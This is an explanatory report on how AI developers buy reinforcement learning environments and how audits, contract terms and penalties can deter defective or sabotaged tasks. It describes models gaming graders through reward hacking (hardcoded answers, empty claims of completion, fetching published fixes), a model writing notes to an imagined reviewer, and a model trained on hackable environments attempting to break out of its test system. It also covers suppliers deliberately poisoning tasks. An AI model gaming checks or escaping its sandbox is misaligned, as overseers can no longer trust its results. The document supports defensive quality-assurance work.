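# Audits, Penalties and Clawbacks for Outside Suppliers of Reinforcement Learning Environments

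## How AI developers buy training environments

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises work, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program or travel website. The model attempts assignments, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training process makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some environments themselves and buy others from outside firms. They buy too many for their own staff to examine individually.

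Like AI developers, manufacturers, health insurers and food retailers cannot check everything they pay for, and they have had this problem for much longer. Such buyers can still audit a small random sample closely and make failure expensive for the supplier through refunds, withheld payment, penalties or lost business. Under some conditions, this threat makes suppliers careful even with items nobody checks, but under others it has very little effect. How well it works for training environments depends largely on what is sold, who makes it, what it costs and what the contracts allow, and only part of that information is public.

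### One spreadsheet task

For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at environment start-ups, large AI developers and newer model companies, nine in calls and nine in writing. One of their examples is an imitation of Excel. The *environment* is the spreadsheet program, with cells and menus that respond as the real ones would. A *task* is one assignment inside it, made of a prompt and a grader. The prompt might ask for a pivot table (a kind of summary table) showing revenue by region from raw data. The *grader* compares the finished table with a reference solution and returns a score. For work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo, the grader is often a second AI model that marks against a rubric, a list of criteria. One spreadsheet clone can have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

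A recorded attempt at a task is a *rollout*, and training needs many rollouts of the same task. Suppose a developer runs 64, and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common family of training algorithms compares each score with the group's average. If two rollouts succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success scores about 0.97 above it and each failure about 0.03 below. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes. If all 64 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is why several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

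If the grader checks only the figures in the finished table, a model can score 1 without building a pivot table. It could add up the revenue some other way and type the totals into blank cells, or copy the answer from the reference file if the supplier carelessly left it in a folder the model can open. Earning a high score without doing what the task intended is called *reward hacking*. The interviewees described real cases from coding, where a model searches for a published solution or looks up later versions of the repository that already contain the fix. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

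For a buyer, a *defect* is a fault that breaches the agreed specification. The spreadsheet task would have one if the reference solution left out a region, so that correct answers scored zero, or if the clone's pivot menu did not work, making the task impossible. These faults waste training time. A grader that accepts typed-in totals does more damage, because the model learns the shortcut and may use it in other tasks.

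### Who sells and who buys

In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments. Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some concentrate on copies of websites and hire overseas developers to reproduce the screens of a food-delivery service or an online shop. Another, Mechanize, concentrates on software engineering.

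Firms that used to sell human-labelled data, among them Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, also sell environments. Their advantage is access to staff. A founder told Barber and Denain that such firms "have the guys", meaning that they can put a large team of contractors on a project faster than a developer could hire one. Scale AI, an older data-labelling company, now runs a catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, from which customers can license finished environments within weeks. The distinction between the start-ups and the labelling firms is also becoming less clear. In July 2026 Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune, having previously been one of its customers. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and graders, while Deeptune builds the imitation software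 in which the tasks run.

AI developers also make environments in-house, and one founder has recently seen "substantially more" of this. Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities confidential. In some fields, especially AI research, the developer also has the best experts.

A handful of companies buy most training environments, and they buy them in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms, is often a start-up's first customer, and wants many suppliers so that prices fall. To manage them, it requires most to use particular software frameworks and has built a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI, on their account, spends more in total but buys from fewer suppliers, and is building its own team for human data. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying. These are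 the judgements of outside analysts, and no company has published its purchasing rules. The differences matter for audits because a developer with a dozen suppliers and a common format can run the same checks on all of them and compare the results, which is harder when each research team buys for itself.

Some employees of AI developers that buy environments have invested in companies that sell them. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the backers of Bespoke Labs, an environment company. Nothing public suggests that these investors choose suppliers or inspect deliveries. But auditors with a stake in the firm they audit are a familiar problem in other industries, and a buyer would want to rule this out.

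### Prices and volumes

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can, in rare cases, reach $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter; a researcher at one of the newer model companies had seen $300,000 to $500,000. For the environment itself, SemiAnalysis, the firm for which Kourabi and Patel write, gives a price of about $20,000 for a simple website copy. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, in which the supplier may sell the same tasks to several developers.

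Training on a task often costs a developer more than buying it. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing to train on a single task, which is more than a task usually costs. The estimate deserves some caution because Mechanize sells environments and the figure supports paying more for good ones. In a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a training run on an openly available model that used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing. That is some $280 a task, which is much lower than Mechanize's estimate but still more than the price of the cheapest tasks.

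The trade seems to have grown considerably since the Epoch interviews, judging by Foody's other figures. He said that tasks cost $50 to $10,000 each and that some leading developers might buy 50,000 a month from Mercor. His host put Mercor's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, up from $1 billion some four months earlier. At $2,000 a task, 50,000 tasks would cost $100 million a month, while $2 billion a year is about $170 million a month from all customers. So either very few buyers order on that scale or most of the tasks in such orders cost far less than $2,000.

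Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up that builds environments for financial work, is at the other end of the size range. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, October 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jerry Wu, claims annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, a profit, and four of the top five American developers of closed models as paying customers. If "mid-eight figures" means something like $50 million, that is more than $5 million for each of its nine employees. The firm relies on a network of outside finance experts, and nine people could hardly produce that much work alone. A buyer therefore deals directly with a very small company, whose total funding to date is $38.5 million, and indirectly with many individuals whom the buyer may never meet.

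No reliable total for the market exists. The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, which Barber and Denain cite, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. Environments are therefore a modest part of a large developer's spending, but a bad batch can waste a good deal of the larger computing budget.

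### Why a defect rarely shows at delivery

Someone using the spreadsheet clone can find a dead menu in a minute. A weak grader is much harder to notice because it scores ordinary attempts correctly and fails only on those its writer didn't anticipate, which a capable model produces often during training. Foody gave the example of a slide deck, where whoever writes the grader has to foresee perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

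Suppliers test environments before delivering them. Foody said that Mercor runs ten rollouts of the model that the customer wants to improve, scores them all, and has software and human reviewers look for scores that seem wrong. A check of ten rollouts will miss most rare loopholes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model stumbles on a loophole in the grader in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance that the loophole turns up at least once in ten rollouts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. In training, where the developer might run 100 rollouts of the task, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Each success then makes the model more likely to use the loophole again, so the rate rises above 1 per cent.

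This problem gets worse over time. Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models, and that they put records of old runs into other stages of training. A grader that worked for last year's model may fail with its successor, and by then the developer has already paid the supplier. Suppliers may not hear about the failure. The founders who spoke to Barber and Denain often did not know whether customers used their products for reinforcement learning or something else.

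When a model fails every attempt at a task, the buyer can't tell from the pass rate whether the task is difficult, as intended, or impossible. One remedy is a blind solve, in which another expert attempts the task without seeing the solution. Foody gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours to make at $150 an hour, or $1,500 in labour. If a blind solve takes about as long, checking the task this way costs roughly as much as making it.

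Inspecting every task in a large order is impractical, even with lighter checks. At one hour per task, reviewing 50,000 tasks a month would take about 310 full-time reviewers who know law, medicine or accounting well enough to catch mistakes.

The number of contributors is another complication. Engineers build the software, contractors write the prompts, solutions and rubrics, and AI models help fill the imitation company with emails and files. A researcher quoted by Barber and Denain asked of the contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Foody thinks a model can't reliably write the rubric for its own mistakes and might get half the criteria wrong. A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot could therefore produce a rubric that reads well but grades answers poorly. The buyer's contract is with the firm, so any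 penalty falls on the firm, which then has to find a way to make its contractors care about the quality of their work.

### What the public contract terms provide

The contracts that AI developers negotiate with environment suppliers are mostly secret, so outsiders do not know how many include random audits, refunds for defective tasks or penalties. The only public documents are a few standard ones from data suppliers and one large buyer.

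Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) and Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) are two examples from the suppliers' side. Appen is another long-standing data-labelling company, and its document is a blank template. Neither agreement was written for training environments, but both show a supplier's opening position, before a customer with bargaining power has asked for changes.

| | Scale AI | Appen |
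|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of work | No procedure in the clauses on services and fees | Five business days to ask for revisions, after which acceptance is automatic |
| Faulty work | Comes "as is", with no warranty | 90-day warranty of work to general industry standards; Appen redoes the work |
| Refund | Fees non-refundable, with a narrow exception for intellectual-property claims | Fees for the faulty part, if Appen cannot redo it |
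| Withholding payment | No set-off; 60 days from the due date to dispute fees | No withholding or offset |
| Liability cap | Six months' fees | Twelve months' fees under the relevant work order |

Under the Appen template, work also counts as accepted once the customer "makes productive use" of it. That is reasonable for labelled photographs but would be awkward for a training environment, because productive use means training, which is when a grader's weaknesses become apparent. The 90-day warranty would still apply after acceptance, but it guarantees only that Appen worked to the industry's general standards, which are hard to identify in such a young industry.

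Scale's terms leave checking quality almost entirely to the customer, who "should evaluate" results for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The clauses on services, fees and warranties provide no credits for poor work and give the customer no right to audit Scale. Scale, however, can ask customers for information to confirm that they are following the rules of use. Scale AI's older *Legacy Scale Product Terms* (2023) are more explicit about one on-demand labelling service that used remote workers, stating that Scale "cannot control the quality" of what they produce.

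A *liability cap* limits the total a supplier can owe under a contract. It would start to matter if a defect spoiled a whole training run, but in an ordinary dispute other terms would limit recovery sooner. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 a quarter on tasks at $1,000 each, and 50 of the 500 tasks are defective. The developer paid $50,000 for those tasks and, at Mechanize's estimate, spent another $120,000 on computing to train on them. Scale's cap would be $1 million if the developer had spent the same in the previous quarter, well above the combined loss of $170,000. But Scale's agreement also excludes indirect losses and any liability for inaccurate data, so the developer probably couldn't recover the $120,000, and the rule against refunds would keep it from recovering the $50,000. Under Appen's terms, the developer could hope for new work or the $50,000, but would probably bear the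 computing cost itself.

It is unclear how much of this survives negotiation. Scale's published terms do not apply to an order under a separately signed agreement, and customers as large as OpenAI or Google presumably sign one. Scale also treats the agreement and every order form as confidential, which helps explain why little has leaked. Quality standards may be set in other documents. For example, the *Annotator Master Services Agreement* between Moonvalley, an AI developer, and the individuals who label its data leaves quality standards and acceptance criteria to each project's description.

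OpenAI (2026) publishes a code of conduct for all its suppliers, updated in October 2026. Suppliers must keep records that show where data, evaluations and benchmarks came from, and must get approval for AI tools that generate work for OpenAI. They must tell OpenAI about limits to quality, and they may not conceal human involvement, synthetic generation or "safety-relevant defects". That wording would cover a contractor who passes off a chatbot's rubric as an expert's. The code also forbids suppliers to dock workers' wages as a disciplinary measure. A penalized supplier therefore has fewer ways to pass the penalty on to the people who wrote the bad tasks, though it can still train them, supervise them more closely or choose not to hire them again.

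OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) allows the company or its auditor to review a supplier's books, records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. The review covers compliance with the security rules (encryption, access to systems, background checks), but not whether a grader scores correctly. If a supplier's breach of those rules causes a security incident, the supplier must reimburse certain costs, up to the limits of liability in its agreement with OpenAI. This wording suggests that these secret agreements commonly contain liability caps of some kind.

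### Careless, cheating and malicious suppliers

How much an audit can achieve depends on why the defects are there. The *careless supplier*, the best-documented type in the trade, saves effort and delivers many faulty tasks without meaning any harm. A researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers let an AI model write the site and barely check it. The researcher said that many useless environments were in circulation as a result. Because such faults are spread throughout a delivery, random sampling works well against them. If 5 per cent of a delivery of 50,000 tasks is faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 faulty tasks, and a competent reviewer needs to recognise only some of them to see that something is wrong.

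The *supplier that cheats for profit* knows that its goods are not what the contract promised. It might bill chatbot output as expert work, invent records of blind solves, or sell "exclusive" tasks twice. The researcher's worry about contractors and language models shows that buyers take this possibility seriously, but doesn't prove that any particular firm has done it. Such a supplier has the same reason to fear a refund as a careless one, but it also has a reason to study the audit and put its best work where it expects the buyer to look.

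A *malicious supplier* plants a defect on purpose, to change how the trained model behaves. None of the remarks that Barber and Denain published describes such a case. Random sampling protects the buyer much less here, because sabotage may need only a few tasks. If five of the 50,000 tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them, and the reviewer still has to recognise the defect as more than an ordinary mistake. Having to refund the fee would not deter a supplier who cared mainly about the model's behaviour.

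## What audits of environments and tasks have found

No AI developer has published a defect rate for the environments it buys. The closest figure comes from Anthropic and covers all its production training environments in spring 2026, without separating those it bought from those it built. Researchers have also audited openly available training sets, and several organisations have rechecked well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) for faults. The reported rates range from about 2 per cent to well over half. Much of that range comes from different definitions of a defect, which makes the term hard to use in a contract.

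### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated review covered every environment before and during training, and a person ruled on each one it flagged, but staff could not keep up with the flags. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It introduced a specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt its review process and asked the owner of each environment to test and fix it.

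During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. The figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. It also doesn't say how many of an environment's tasks had to be faulty before the whole environment counted. Anthropic refers to "environment owners" without saying whether any were outside suppliers, so the figure can't be used to compare the quality of bought environments with that of environments built in-house.

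The true rate was probably higher. Anthropic admits that its monitors miss some flawed environments, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training. An audit of a supplier has the same weakness, so its *detection probability*, the chance that a fault is both sampled and recognised, can be low even when the sample is large.

Flagged environments could return only after being repaired and recertified. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, it reported a renewed effort to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour.

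Anthropic had already lost three days of training to faulty environments in February 2026, when it rolled back a model called Mythos Preview that had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when the task mentioned no reviewer. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test system and attack other organisations' computers more than it had before this training. A normal run would mix hackable environments with sound ones, so the harm from a 10 per cent share is still unknown.

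### Audits of other training sets

The most detailed public account of such an audit comes from the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on 147 environments, which the team audited before training and every one to three days during it. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 recorded sessions. Software searched the records for suspicious signs, such as a command that opened the grader's files or many sessions ending on exactly the same score. The team then reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had done.

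Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 of these, the environment gave the model part of the answer, usually through feedback or an error message. In 34, the grader marked wrongly or the task was broken, and in 16, giving the same answer every time earned much of the score. If each repository held one environment, more than three-quarters of the 147 environments needed some repair. That count includes crashes and time-outs, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's much lower figure. More worrying for a buyer, they first noticed many types of fault in rollouts rather than in code review, despite auditing the environments before launch.

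Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined how often tests had rewarded a wrong answer. SWE-smith, a public collection, contains 5,016 rollouts that its makers used to train a coding agent, each kept because its code passed the task's tests. Rajan took 873 whose code differed from the reference fix and ran both versions on the same inputs. In 19.4 per cent of cases, the two behaved differently on something the task description covered. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes detected the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in a table written into its code.

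The same method gave 5.4 per cent in a second public set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3 per cent in a third, from NVIDIA. AI models made all these judgements, and two reviews of the SWE-smith rollouts disagreed, so that rate could be anywhere from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. These percentages are shares of rewarded rollouts, whereas Anthropic counted environments.

Persistent checking seems to keep the rate of cheating low. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that tried to cheat in the environments before training, followed by regular audits of the rollouts. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts throughout. Confirmed cheats also received a score of zero, so that training would not reinforce them.

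There is much less evidence from inside the suppliers. A former worker at an unnamed supplier, who posts as @SkyeSharkie, claims that nearly all its environments were rushed and that staff built tasks around whatever still worked. The worker also claims that the firm strongly discouraged staff from marking environments as bugged, because doing so reduced the volume of data. This is a single unverified account, but if it is typical, buyers shouldn't rely on a supplier's own bug count, since a low count may only mean that staff were discouraged from reporting bugs.

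### Faults in well-known benchmarks

OpenAI audited two sets of coding problems taken from real software projects. In both, a model reads a description of a bug or new feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the older set, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set built by Scale AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch maintains.

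| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | At least six engineers per problem; another team re-checked any fault they flagged | AI agents with a researcher's final judgement; separately, five engineers per task | An AI-assisted review, then people |
| Selection | 138 of 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | An automated filter picked 286 of 731 public tasks for close review | The whole set of 350 problems |
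| Defect | Tests that demand unstated details or unstated features, and other serious faults | Overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading prompts, or tests that pass incomplete work | An error that led Epoch to correct or remove the problem |
| Result | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) of the 731 | 147 problems, or 42% |

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. It represents about 82 of 138 problems. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the full set would be about 16 per cent. Selecting problems this way also turns up tests that reject correct solutions but tends to miss tests that accept incorrect ones. In one example, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.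 Such faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed each problem in 2024, when OpenAI selected the 500 from 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI's overall estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, about 30 per cent broken, lies between the agents' count and the engineers'. Neither group closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision by Scale AI and another developer, Reflection AI, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 per cent. A task can be worth improving without being broken, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's estimate was too low. If a buyer had paid $1,000 for each task and could reclaim the price of the defective ones, the refund would be $200,000 by the agents' count, $249,000 by the engineers' and $480,000 if every repaired or retired task counted as defective.

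The number of faulty problems found in FrontierMath also rose during the review. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

For imitation websites and office software, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a smaller check of five computer-use benchmarks, in which 15.3 per cent of 150 sampled "fail" verdicts were wrong. The check did not cover "pass" verdicts, where reward hacking would appear.

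All of these are benchmarks, and bought training tasks could be better or worse. They could be better because a supplier can write a grader for the task, while the two coding sets reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one change. Also, as models solve the sound problems in a benchmark, the broken ones make up a growing share of what is left, which partly explains the 59.4 per cent. Training tasks could be worse because an exclusive batch may have only one customer to find its faults, while many outsiders examine a famous benchmark. The benchmark figures therefore can't be used to estimate the defect rate in what suppliers deliver. They do suggest that expert review alone is unlikely to bring that rate close to zero, so a contract that treated any defect as a breach would probably put every supplier in breach.

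### A definition of defect for contracts

A warranty of work to "general industry standards", like the one in Appen's template, gives an auditor very little to measure. The audits suggest a more specific clause, under which a task is sound if its reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing scores zero, an independent expert can solve it, and deliberate attempts to cheat fail. It is not publicly known whether any supplier has signed such a clause.

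Running the reference solution through the grader is the easiest check, and it catches basic faults. Zarov and colleagues found 982 tasks in one open set without the reference programs they needed. Rajan had an AI model write extra tests to block known cheats, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. A supplier that uses AI to write graders and never runs the reference solution through them could deliver many impossible tasks. But the check shows only that the reference and the grader agree, so it does not catch an error in the answer key that both share.

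The do-nothing check needs to cover agents that only claim to have done the work. Centific, a supplier that audits its own environments before delivery, describes a task that required checking profit margins in a set of pricing sheets. The agent built to solve it properly made 75 tool calls but lost to an agent that made none and wrote a paragraph asserting that everything was complete. The check should also cover constant answers. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, a program that printed "error" for every input received 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that result.

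One remedy is to correct the score for chance. In another of their environments, the expected response in 93 per cent of the visible test cases of one type was to reject the input, so a program that always rejects would get 93 per cent of them right. A measure called Youden's *J* adds the share of valid inputs that the program accepts to the share of invalid inputs that it rejects, then subtracts 1. The program that always rejects scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Guessing by coin flip also scores 0 on average, and a perfect program scores 1.

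An independent expert who solves a task blind can expose a wrong answer key or hidden requirements like the `get_annotation` name. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task that had revised instructions, working from the text alone. The project's 23 engineers spent 404 hours in total, about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks repaired or retired, and AI agents did part of the auditing. Spending that much time per task is affordable for a sample. An expert may fail at a sound task because it is difficult, so a fair contract would ask for a second attempt or a specific account of what is wrong.

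Whether attempts to cheat succeed depends heavily on which model makes them. Rajan asked AI models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. Both had seen part of the reference fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0 per cent. The same tasks could therefore pass or fail an audit depending on the model used, so the contract has to name the model, the number of attempts and what the model may see.

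Larger attacks have found loopholes at similar rates. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, told to look for shortcuts but not shown the graders, cheated successfully on 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks, or 22 per cent. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports 323 hackable environments. Both papers report 3,632 cheating rollouts, so they probably describe the same attacks and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

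Tasks still need this check after careful repair. Rajan found a loophole in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, even after the 404 hours of work on it. One passing solution was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

Suppliers need some protection too. When Rajan's attacker could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "cheats" were correct fixes, and a buyer who didn't check would have demanded refunds for good tasks. An AI judge's verdict is weak evidence in such a dispute. Its verdicts that a new test blocked a cheat were right in only 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. A test that the reference solution passes and the cheat fails is much better evidence, because either side can run it. Rajan produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

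A contract also needs a tolerable failure rate. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, would fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment itself fails in more than 5 per cent of cases. According to research that *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* summarises, a grader that makes random mistakes can still teach the right behaviour, as long as it accepts good work more often than bad. Repeatedly accepting the same kind of bad work can stall or wreck training, so a buyer would reasonably want a larger refund for that than for random mistakes.

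### Faults that these checks miss

A task can pass all four checks and still reward the wrong behavior. For example, a model asked to cancel one meeting could delete the whole calendar and get full marks if the grader only checks that the meeting is gone. The reference solution and the human expert would both pass legitimately, an idle agent would score zero, and an attacker looking for ways to avoid the work might never try deleting more than it was asked to. Catching this requires comparing everything that changed with everything that should have changed.

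Some graders are too tolerant. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when other values were missing. An AI agent given an hour per task to attack the graders had finished four of these five tasks, and its attacks failed on all four. Deliberately damaging the reference solution takes little effort and would be a sensible addition to the contract's list.

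Other faults appear only when many rollouts run at once. Auriel W describes an imitation sales database that returns records several minutes old when it is busy. The model makes a sensible decision based on the old records, receives a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Zarov and colleagues fixed 24 repositories in which agents working at the same time interfered with shared files, counters or graders. An auditor who tries one task at a time on an otherwise idle machine will probably miss both problems.

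When one loophole is closed, the model can also find another. Zarov and colleagues removed the later project history from a set of coding tasks called OpenSWE because the model could find the real fix there. In a later audit, the model instead downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. If a later model finds such a route, the task would still count as sound at delivery under a definition tied to a named attacker. The buyer would then have to pay for the repair unless the contract also covered faults that emerge during training.

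## How large a penalty a rare audit needs

Once a contract defines a defect, the buyer has to decide how much the supplier should lose when an audit finds defects. A buyer who examines 20 tasks in 1,000 leaves most of the work unchecked, so a supplier that cuts corners can hope to keep the money it saves. The standard way to calculate a penalty large enough to deter this comes from the economics of crime.

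### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as a gamble. The offender gains something and risks a punishment, and goes ahead if the gamble is worth more than the best alternative use of the same time and money. For a supplier that cares only about its average profit, the calculation is short. Let *g* be the gain from misconduct, *q* the detection probability and *F* the penalty. On average, misconduct earns g − qF, so it stops paying once

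F ≥ g/q.

The multiplier is 1/q, where q is the probability that audits catch misconduct. The penalty must be twice the gain if audits catch misconduct half the time, and ten times the gain if they catch it one time in ten. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

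This makes rare audits look attractive. Catching offenders takes time from police and courts (or, in this trade, expert reviewers), while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the product qF, the cheapest policy is to cut detection almost to zero and raise the fine to match. He thought similar pressure to save money might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them.

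The simple condition leaves out people who are punished by mistake. Stigler pointed out that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because honesty then offers less protection. The same happens in an audit. A careful supplier also delivers a few defects, and an unlucky sample may contain several of them. If a careless supplier pays the penalty with probability q₁ and a careful one with probability q₀, carelessness adds only (q₁ − q₀)F to the supplier's average costs. The condition becomes

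F ≥ g/(q₁ − q₀).

If careful suppliers paid as often as careless ones, no penalty of any size would make care worthwhile.

### A contract for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each. The figures are invented, though the price is within the usual range. Careful work costs the supplier $600 a task and leaves 3 per cent of tasks defective. Careless work costs $300 a task and leaves 30 per cent defective. The supplier's profit is $400,000 if it is careful and $700,000 if it is careless, so it gains $300,000 from carelessness. The buyer checks 20 tasks drawn at random. Its reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the defective tasks in the sample and never mistake a sound task for a defective one.

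For each task drawn from a careless delivery, the chance that reviewers find a defect is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 per cent. For a careful delivery it is 2.1 per cent. Among 20 tasks, they will find about four defects on average in the first case and fewer than one in the second. Since a careful supplier will sometimes have one or two, the buyer imposes the penalty only when reviewers find at least three. The chance that they find fewer than three in the careless delivery is

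0.79²⁰ + 20 × 0.21 × 0.79¹⁹ + 190 × 0.21² × 0.79¹⁸ ≈ 0.18,

where the three terms are the chances of finding no defects, one and two. The careless supplier therefore pays about 82 per cent of the time. The same sum with 0.021 in place of 0.21 shows that the careful supplier pays only 0.8 per cent of the time. The necessary penalty is $300,000 divided by the difference, or about $368,000. A careful supplier would lose an average of $3,000 to wrongful penalties, which is less than 1 per cent of its profit.

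Other sample sizes and triggers give different results:

| Tasks audited | Defects that trigger the penalty | Careless supplier pays | Careful supplier pays | Penalty needed | Average cost to a careful supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 69% | 10% | $507,000 | $51,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 65% | 1.8% | $472,000 | $8,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 94% | 6.5% | $342,000 | $22,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 82% | 0.8% | $368,000 | $3,000 |
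| 40 | 4 | 98% | 1.0% | $309,000 | $3,000 |

With 20 audits, a trigger of two defects allows a slightly smaller penalty than a trigger of three, but careful suppliers pay it eight times as often. Doubling the sample to 40 lowers the penalty to close to its minimum of $300,000. If examining a task costs as much as making one carefully, the extra 20 audits cost the buyer $12,000.

The size of the delivery hardly affects these percentages, provided it is much larger than the sample. Auditing 20 tasks out of 50,000 lowers the audit rate from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but a careless supplier would still pay the penalty about 82 per cent of the time. The gain would be $15 million and the penalty needed would be about $18.4 million, still 37 per cent of the contract price.

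A fixed audit rate works badly for small orders. A buyer that audited 2 per cent of a 100-task order would examine two tasks, so it could never find three defects. Even if one defect triggered the penalty, a careless supplier would pay only 38 per cent of the time and a careful one 4 per cent. The penalty would have to be about $90,000 on a $100,000 contract. When defects are widespread, a buyer with a dozen suppliers should focus more on examining enough tasks from each one than on the percentage it audits.

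### Five bad tasks in 1,000

Now suppose the supplier knowingly delivers five bad tasks and does careful work on the rest. Each bad task has a 2 per cent chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 70 per cent chance of being recognised as bad, so its overall chance of being caught is 1.4 per cent. The chance that reviewers catch at least one of the five is 1 − 0.986⁵, or about 6.8 per cent. The penalty must then be about 15 times the gain.

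A supplier that skimps on five tasks saves $1,500, so a penalty of about $22,000 would be enough to deter it. But if an outsider paid the supplier $100,000 to tamper with five tasks, the penalty would have to be about $1.5 million, which is more than the price of the whole contract and possibly more than the supplier owns.

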